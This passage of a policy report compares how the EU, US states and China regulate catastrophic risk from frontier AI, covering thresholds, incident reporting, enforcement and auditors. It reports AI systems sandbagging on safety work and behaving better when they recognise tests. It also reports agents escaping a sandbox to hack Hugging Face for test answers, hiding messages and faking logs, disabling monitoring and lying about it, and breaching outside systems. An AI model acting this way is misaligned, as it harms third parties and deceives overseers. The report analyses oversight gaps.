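A threshold of two is of little use in law when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. Two companies could honestly report 1.7 and 2.3 from much the same evidence, and only the second would have to act. California's ban on misleading statements would probably not settle such a case, because it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty around it, which would have been the most useful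 information for readers.

Outsiders also cannot check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason deserves some weight, since publishing the evidence could increase the risk it describes, but it is not a reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator. The EU's AI Office can demand such material in confidence, while SB 53 does not require a company to give the state a fuller version of its model report.

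Legislators may also regulate the wrong stage. Representative Trahan's November proposal would reportedly require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI helping people rather than working alone, so such a rule might not have applied to the doubling.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In August, Anthropic did not believe its models had reached the threshold. After reading the group's November findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already, as quoted by thezvi. In the statement ETV Bharat carried, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its policy. A company can base such a decision on observed progress or on what it expects from its next models.

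Acting on a forecast makes sense for this risk because better security takes months to build. A company that waits for proof of a doubling may by then be using a much stronger model to work on the next one. The EU code similarly makes providers estimate when their models will pass the next risk tier. But a forecast is even harder for an official to check than a test result, and a company that wanted to avoid a threshold could forecast slower progress.

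How much the law adds depends on which document contains the threshold. Anthropic can change version 3 of its policy at any time, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company has a separate "frontier compliance framework", which the critic Nathan Calvin says has no binding provisions on internal deployment, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, and if Anthropic relies on that framework under SB 53, California could not fine the company for ignoring a promise about internal use that appears only in its other policy. California could still object that the framework omits internal risks, which the statute requires it to cover.

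### When a model does worse work on safety

Companies increasingly use models to help with safety research, including the tests that assessments depend on. A model that secretly underperformed on this work would distort the assessment. This is plausible, since China's Governance Framework 3.0 cites industry reports of models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test.

Suppose a company gives a model two matched sets of 100 coding tasks, one described as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. If the model completes 30 of the first set and 45 of the second, it is completing a third fewer safety tasks than it can, which the company would not find out from the first set alone.

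Such a gap would undermine a basic assumption of self-testing, that a low score means low ability, but it would not show that the model was trying to escape control. If a company asks a model to look for weaknesses in its safeguards and the model finds few, the safeguards may be good or the model may have done a poor job.

The EU code already tells providers to use methods that make deliberate underperformance less likely. One practical method would be to compare results under different descriptions, as in this example. None of the three US state laws requires such a comparison. It is also unclear whether California would treat covert underperformance as a reportable incident, because poor work on a coding task may not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

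### Models that recognise a test

In the 2025 study with Apollo Research, OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions fell roughly 30-fold, but the models often realised that their alignment was being tested, as Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports. Some of the improvement may therefore occur only when the models think they are being tested.

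OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated than its predecessor did.

Comparisons between models can be distorted when some recognise tests more often than others. Suppose two models both misbehave in 4% of cases when they do not recognise a test, and never when they do. The older model recognises 20% of tests, so testers record misbehaviour in 3.2% of cases. The newer one recognises 80%, so testers record it in 0.8%. The newer model looks four times safer, although the two are equally dangerous in ordinary use.

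The EU code lets a provider skip outside testing if a comparison with an older model shows that the new one is "similarly safe or safer". For loss of control, a provider that claims this exception should also have to show that the new model does not recognise tests more often than the older one. Otherwise, its scores could improve just because it is better at recognising tests.

More realistic tests help, but a more capable model may recognize those as tests too. Records of real use are better evidence, because a model is less likely to mistake ordinary work for a test. OpenAI learned about its long-running model's failures this way. But a company gets this evidence only after giving the model real access, so it makes sense to start with few users, limited permissions and close monitoring. California's incident reports exclude deception during tests designed to provoke it. This spares companies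 from reporting every such result, but the state may not learn of a deceptive tendency until it appears in real use.

### Does any rule cover slow harm to society?

People might hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose the skill to take them back, or a few companies might gain lasting control over an economy. These long-term dangers could arise without an AI system escaping human control or any single disaster.

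The EU's rules come closest to covering gradual harm. Systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, and the code lists the concentration of power as a danger to consider. But the risk must be specific to the most advanced models, and it is not one of the four that every signatory must assess. The US state laws leave out gradual harm because they require the harm to come from a single incident. South Korea's test of a widespread and serious effect on people's lives could include it, though in January the ministry said no model met the criteria. China's frameworks discuss social risks only as guidance.

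Even a willing provider would find such an assessment difficult. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) write that AI's societal impacts are harder to evaluate than its abilities, partly because people need time to fit AI into their work. A model's effects in its first month may be a poor guide to its effects after five years, and by then the company will have replaced it several times.

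Responsibility is also hard to divide. Suppose five companies' models together remove most of the junior jobs in a profession, so that nobody learns to do the senior ones. Each company could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because customers would switch to another. The AI Office has restricted "marginal risk" clauses, which apply this reasoning to other dangers, but it would struggle to tell any one of the five companies what to do instead.

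### Should the duties cover only measurable risks?

There is a respectable case for requiring clear tests. Nobody could enforce China's instruction to "exercise caution" toward AI that might replicate itself, because it set no test for compliance. A vague duty can even do harm if it produces reassuring paperwork. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but thought the report's evidence could not support it. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had more confidence in it than the underlying survey justified. With clear tests, companies also know in advance what they have to do, and officials can treat competitors alike.

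But whether a risk can be measured depends on the tests available, not on how large the risk is. METR's tasks were too short to give precise estimates once models could complete work that takes a human 16 hours or more. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research also stopped distinguishing between models. A law limited to measurable risks would have reduced a company's duties as its models grew more capable, and given the company less reason to pay for better tests.

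Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, add that it is difficult to anticipate every form these risks may take, and that private companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. This is a good argument for outside judgement, but it does not establish how outsiders should judge.

The better approach is to set different duties depending on whether a risk can be soundly tested. The law can require a sound test where one exists and attach consequences to the result. For other risks, it can require a company to disclose its range of estimates, explain which evidence would change its mind, and report when a test has stopped working. Officials can enforce these duties without knowing the true risk, because they only need to check whether the company did these things. A rule could also treat a threshold as crossed once the company can no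 longer show that its model is below it, much as OpenAI and others have done with biological weapons.

Requiring companies to show that their models fall below a risk threshold would not work for slow harm to society, because they could almost never show it. Governments are better placed to track such harm, since they already collect figures on employment, education and market power, and no provider can see what its competitors' models are doing. Providers could contribute data on how people use their models, which statistical offices cannot easily get from anyone else.

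## Who checks the assessments, and what happens when providers fall short?

By early December 2026, no authority had publicly fined a provider for failing to assess or report a catastrophic risk. The EU has sent formal questions to providers, and California has sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than SB 53. Both actions followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. California's emergency office says OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

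### What each authority can do

The EU's AI Office has the widest powers. As Christoph explains, it can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

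The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini. A provider can end a formal case early by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

In the three US states, enforcement requires the attorney general to sue. The penalty clause of California's SB 53, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, applies when a large provider fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. None of the three state laws lets an official withdraw a model.

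China's internet regulator, the CAC, can run its own tests on a public chatbot and keep it offline until satisfied with the results. The Interim Measures also allow the authorities to warn a provider, order corrections and suspend a service. There is no known public case of them doing so over weapons, malware or loss of control.

| Authority | Maximum fine | Known use on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
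| European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information, no fine |
| California attorney general | $1 million per violation of SB 53 | A lawsuit under other laws |
| New York attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None, as the act starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None, as the act starts in January 2027 |
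| CAC | 200,000 yuan under the rules on human-like services | None known |

For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine is €300 million. California would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach a similar sum. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's new office can also charge a large provider $1,000 for each day it operates without its ownership filing. A full year of those charges comes to only $365,000.

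### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking and confined them to a sandbox whose only route out was an internal service that fetches software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test.

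About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over about two and a half days, according to California's complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July before knowing who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the attackers were its own models.

#### Did California's law require a report?

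At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident clearly do not fit, because nobody was hurt and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the attack involved the fourth kind, deception of the provider to get around its controls. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. KQED writes that this exclusion expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, though this would fit poorly with its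 description of the attack as a "warning shot", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The office's conclusion is therefore open to challenge. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for a stronger SB 53.

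#### Did EU law?

The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before making their incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

It is disputed whether they had to. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The Act excludes models in research and development, which could apply to one of the attacking models because it was unreleased. But the Commission holds that a provider's duties begin with the main training run. The case for a duty is stronger for the other attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale by late July. If the Act covers models only from their release, the period in which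 this attack happened falls outside it.

### The other incidents of 2026

| Incident | Event | Provider knew | Disclosure | Duty to report to an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | By September | Australian government told in September | None in Australia; doubtful elsewhere |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | 21 July | California's office says no; EU disputed |
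| Claude models break into three organisations | By July | By 30 July | 30 July | Unlikely in California; EU disputed |
| Claude sends police a false tip | July | About two months later | 9 October | Probably none |
| OpenAI agents disable monitoring | By October | By October | October | Possible in California |

The Medicare case shows how a gap in the rules can delay news of a breach. An agent entered a government's system in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. Australia has no law yet that requires an AI provider to report such a breach, California's law focuses on deaths, injuries and very large damage, and the harm occurred outside the EU.

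Anthropic first disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The company's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covered further actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Fortune described one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police marked the tip as spam and called the delay in telling them "unacceptable". The delay does not appear to have broken any AI law, since the tip injured nobody and did not deceive Anthropic.

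The incident most likely to require a report in California harmed no one outside OpenAI. In October, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). ABC News reported that one agent then falsely denied it. Because this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests does not apply, and the duty to report depends only on whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence.

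OpenAI may have reported the incident. The public cannot find out, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

The public has learned a fair amount from voluntary disclosure, but not everything. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune. California says in its complaint that the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, and the larger one is not a count of cyberattacks. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

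The New York and Illinois laws will not close the gap when they take effect, because most of their text comes from California's law. A 72-hour reporting deadline does not apply to incidents that fall outside the legal definition.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is sensible, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports will miss the important ones. But the law could add a narrow requirement that would avoid that problem. Providers would have to report whenever their model enters another organisation's system without permission, whatever the damage, and tell that organisation at the same time. This requirement would have covered all of the break-ins above.

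### The first EU inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. More than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data received questions about those summaries and about copyright. The office separately asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release.

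OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the EU AI Office's information requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation into agents that hacked outside organisations. The office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report.

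A request is the mildest of the office's formal powers and does not imply a breach, but a provider that ignores one or gives misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers fall short, the office can then evaluate the models. It could probably ask about the July attacks even though they happened before its powers began, since the duties had applied for a year by then. A fine for conduct before 2 August would be easier to contest.

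Outsiders have only limited ways to report problems. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about model providers' duties. Companies that build products on a model have a separate channel, and people who work with a provider can report anonymously. A business whose only connection to a model is being attacked by it belongs to neither group.

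### Has anyone broken SB 53?

The first public allegation came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High cybersecurity level in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that at that level the framework required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

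OpenAI responded that it was "confident in our compliance", Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It argued that the safeguards apply only when high cyber ability coincides with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

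If the wording was ambiguous, the dispute shows how a vague framework can protect the company that wrote it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge could do the same here. Otherwise, a provider gains from leaving its promises unclear and explaining them after a release.

The July attack raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. In its framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought the attacking models had reached it, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may…* (2026). The models had found an unknown flaw and broken into a real company without human direction. But the definition of Critical requires flaws "of all severity levels", and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project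 acknowledged that the attack might not meet it. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

Nolan calls the framework a voluntary commitment. That was true before 2026, but SB 53 now makes the framework enforceable.

SB 53 also lets a company weaken its promises if it publishes and justifies the changes. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades nine leading companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development near certain danger levels, KQED reports. The index grades safety practice, not legal compliance, so a poor grade is not evidence of a breach.

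No lawsuit under SB 53 is publicly known. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that the company violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth before safety.

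OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs have found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had investigated openly, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, and no court has ruled on either side's claims.

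Under the older laws, Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. The fines under the older laws are small, at $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control against the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person who received one, as a separate violation.

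The disadvantage is uncertainty, because public nuisance is a broad doctrine and a judge would have to decide, with little precedent, what safe testing of a frontier model looks like. The claim about misleading statements is more conventional, because the court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its records.

Other states have acted without any frontier AI law. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

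### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays?

In finance, companies normally pay their own auditors, who follow established standards and answer to their own regulator. AI auditors so far have no such standards or regulator. Illinois limits financial ties between auditors and providers, but a provider still chooses its auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the following year.

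California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with state law must register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. A second, voluntary tier will give some organisations a state credential. Governor Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

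Neither law requires an AI company to commission an audit. An audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, so the company has reason to commission one, but also to want a favourable result.

Who pays the auditor may matter less than who decides what the auditor examines. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. Mission Local reports that the investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They still learned a great deal about what the agents did, but under those terms even an honest and skilled investigator could not establish what OpenAI knew and when.

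It would be better if the regulator chose the auditor and set the scope, and a charge on all large providers paid for the audits. New York already makes large providers share the costs of its new office, which is a precedent for the funding.

### Do regulators have the expertise?

The AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

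The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Until these exist, its power to evaluate a model depends heavily on outside experts and the provider's cooperation.

In California, an emergency agency receives reports and the attorney general can sue providers. In late 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

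The expertise a regulator needs depends on the breach. A lawyer can establish that a company missed a deadline or skipped a test it had promised to run. Deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, or whether the models that attacked Hugging Face were Critical, requires people who can test frontier models and have access to the versions the company used. SB 53 doesn't give California a right to that access, so the state would have to seek it through a subpoena or a lawsuit.

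## How do the national approaches differ when applied to one model?

Suppose a provider with $2 billion in annual revenue is about to release a chatbot and will also use the underlying model in its companion app. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and will run it only on its own servers. In its tests, novices with the model got somewhat further towards making a known biological weapon than novices with only the internet.

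The provider wants to launch in China, the EU, California and Utah, a US state without a frontier AI law. None of them would require an official to review the weapons test before launch. Chinese officials must check the chatbot before launch, but mainly for other things. The table assumes that the app has 2 million registered users in each place and that the provider has signed the EU's code of practice.

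| | China | EU | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the provider assess? | The chatbot's content and the companion app's safety, but not help with weapons | The model's systemic risks, including biological weapons | Catastrophic risk, by the method in its own framework | Nothing on severe risks |
| Who sees the weapons result? | Nobody, unless officials ask | The AI Office, in detail | The public, in a summary | Nobody under state law, but California's summary is public |
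| Does release need approval? | In practice yes, for the chatbot | No | No | No |
| Who could stop the model? | The CAC, before or after release | The AI Office, mainly after release | A court, if the attorney general sued under older laws, or the US Commerce Department | The US Commerce Department, if its disputed export powers reach that far |

### Where the test result goes

The provider would submit the most paperwork in China, but none of it would have to include the weapons test. Besides the chatbot filing and the companion assessment, the provider would register its algorithm. According to *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026), registration requires the type of algorithm, its field of use, its core logic, the sources of its training data and a self-assessment. Recommendation algorithms made up 64% of the registry in January 2026 and generative AI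 only 12%, which may explain why the form doesn't cover pathogens. Officials with a test account could ask the chatbot about pathogens, but a refusal would show only that the safeguard worked that time, not what the model could do without it.

The EU's AI Office would learn the most, because the provider's report must compare the risk with and without safeguards and justify the release. The office might not receive the report until launch day, or the full version until three weeks later. Even so, few regulators get anything comparable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 16 of the 20 jurisdictions it studied, which include the EU, South Korea, Japan and Kenya, had at least one provision on risk assessment. Fewer than a quarter of these provisions required anyone to share the result with a named authority.

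"Some help" is a difficult case in California. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as published by AGORA, requires "expert-level assistance" with a weapon and excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere. The provider could argue that its model helped the novices no more than a good textbook would. It would still have to publish a summary of the assessment and its results, and could not mislead the public about them.

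The provider's own framework would determine whether it had to do anything more. If the framework promised extra safeguards for a model that gives novices "significant" help, the provider might decide that the help was not significant. The attorney general would have to show that this decision violated the framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The attorney general would also need a reason to investigate. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

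Utah nearly enacted a similar law. House Bill 286 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The provider would have had to publish a safety plan, as well as a child protection plan for any chatbot with 1 million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The companion app would have met that user threshold only if at least half of its registered users were active each month.

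Utah's bill cleared a House committee without dissent. Then the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. For now, people in Utah can read what the provider publishes for California, but their state cannot punish the provider for breaking its framework.

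### Who could stop the release

China's internet regulator could keep the chatbot offline indefinitely. In 2023, companies delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI, CNA reports. In the EU, the provider decides first and must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. The AI Office can step in later.

No state official in California or Utah could block the model by order. The federal Commerce Department might be able to block it in both states, judging by its June letter to Anthropic about the company's models. The letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, Anthropic wrote the day it arrived. According to Mondaq, Anthropic said it disabled the affected models for everyone because it could not separate foreigners from other users at short notice.

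Using the same method against this provider would raise the same legal doubts. Officials would also have to know about the test result before launch, and nobody has a duty to tell them. The government selects models for its voluntary review by their hacking ability, so it might not include a model whose main danger is biological.

Only China would require a safety assessment for the companion app. The app has twice the number of registered users that triggers an assessment, and switching to a new model could trigger another. The EU would mainly require notices, and California would mainly require notices and a crisis protocol. None of these duties depends on the model's training compute.

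### Why do the systems differ?

China's binding rules grew out of the state's control over what the public reads. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call politically sensitive content the core driver of those rules. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly finds that China classifies risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse. That explains why even a weak chatbot needs a filing, and why the forms have no place for tests of whether a strong model could help someone build weapons. Economic goals probably matter too. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, and the government wants AI used in every part of the economy. Strict tests of dangerous abilities before release would slow both publication and adoption.

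But political control does not explain the companion rules, many of which protect teenagers and suicidal users, or why the government's AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons and loss of control. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the 2025 version of the framework was mainly for a domestic audience rather than for diplomacy, despite its official English translation. It was released during China's own cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meeting a week later, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. Political control therefore explains what China has made compulsory much better than it explains what Chinese officials worry about.

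The EU's rules are closer to product safety law for a single market, which fits their broad definition of systemic risk and their coverage of any company that sells there. The EU can also be demanding without burdening its own companies much, because most of the best-known providers with these duties are American.

Product safety law, however, often requires third-party approval before sale. Under the AI Act, AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs a third-party conformity assessment. A model that might help someone make a pathogen needs no such approval. One likely reason is that engineers know much better how to test a medical device than such a model. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) says that even the EU's code gives too little practical guidance on implementing its risk tiers.

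In the United States, state laws rely mainly on disclosure, with lawsuits as a backup. Colorado moved toward this approach in May 2026, when it replaced its AI Act with a law based on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Legislators have good reason not to drive away the world's leading developers, which are American.

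The federal government's actions in 2026 do not fit this pattern. In February, the White House fought a Utah bill that required little more than disclosure. Four months later, the administration forced two models off the market, which neither the EU nor China is publicly known to have done over a severe risk. A concern for national power explains both actions better than a preference for disclosure does, because officials wanted American companies to move fast and wanted to keep a dangerous tool away from foreigners.

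Views within the industry also differ. Two days before the June letter, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, though it said the action against its own models was neither fair nor based on facts, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

### Could one assessment serve several regulators?

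Regulators could share the evidence from the provider's tests much more easily than a verdict on it. Any regulator could use a record of who the novices in the tests were, which version of the model they had and how far each got. Whether the extra help the model gave them is acceptable depends on each jurisdiction's rules and, in the EU and California, partly on the risk limits the provider sets for itself.

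The provider could already use one set of evidence for the EU and California. The EU report would contain most of what California requires in its summary, and SB 53 lets a company publish that summary as part of a larger document, such as a system card. SB 53 also requires a large provider's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. If experts agreed on a standard for trials with novices, large providers would have to explain how they approach it, without a new law.

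In the EU, an international standard would give providers a presumption of conformity only if it became a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out.

Very little of this evidence would help with the Chinese filing, which needs hundreds of answers on discrimination, politics and other content. The provider would realistically need one assessment for Europe and America and another for China.

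*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, takes a more optimistic view. It argues that governments are converging on four dangers (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and uncontrollable systems), on a compute threshold of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, and on testing before release.

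The article is right about the shared worries but overstates how far the law addresses them. It places a tier of China's governance framework near 10^26 FLOP, although that framework grades risks by other criteria. It also treats a Shanghai laboratory's framework as evidence of official Chinese policy and counts Brazil's pending bill as a law.

#### Recognising foreign evaluators

Other industries avoid repeated testing through mutual recognition. National accreditation bodies check that laboratories and certifiers are competent, and international arrangements called IAF and ILAC commit those bodies to accepting one another's checks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries' AI governance, counts membership in either arrangement as a sign that a country can cooperate across borders.

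Membership alone would do little for this provider because a laboratory needs an agreed standard to test against, and none exists yet for a model's help with biological weapons. Accreditation also doesn't determine how much help is acceptable. Regulators could start by recognising one another's evaluators while reaching their own conclusions about the results. California will begin registering AI auditors in 2029 and the EU is still working out what qualifies an external evaluator, so the two could still agree on common criteria.

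Evaluators also need access to the model, and governments increasingly restrict it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that China requires companies to store personal information and "important data" locally and to get approval before sending it abroad. These rules could prevent a foreign auditor from examining a Chinese system remotely. American investment reviews and export controls create similar barriers for foreign auditors of American systems. Under the Commerce Department's June letter, even a European evaluator would have needed a US licence to test Anthropic's models.

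### What the United States and China have agreed

The U.S. and China first held official talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024. The Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the talks then lapsed until alarm over Anthropic's Mythos revived them in spring 2026.

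The GCSP article reports that in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Such a protocol would be directly relevant to a model that helps novices with a biological weapon. But the September 2026 agreement, as announced in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), included only a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents.

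The channel would not carry the provider's test result, because a worrying test result is not an incident. It might not carry many incidents either. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that one trigger would be an AI agent entering a system in either country without permission. The United States has no federal duty to report such a break-in, and California's emergency office decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported.

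An exchange of testing methods would be more useful in this case. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The main result he announced afterwards was instead that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The next meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

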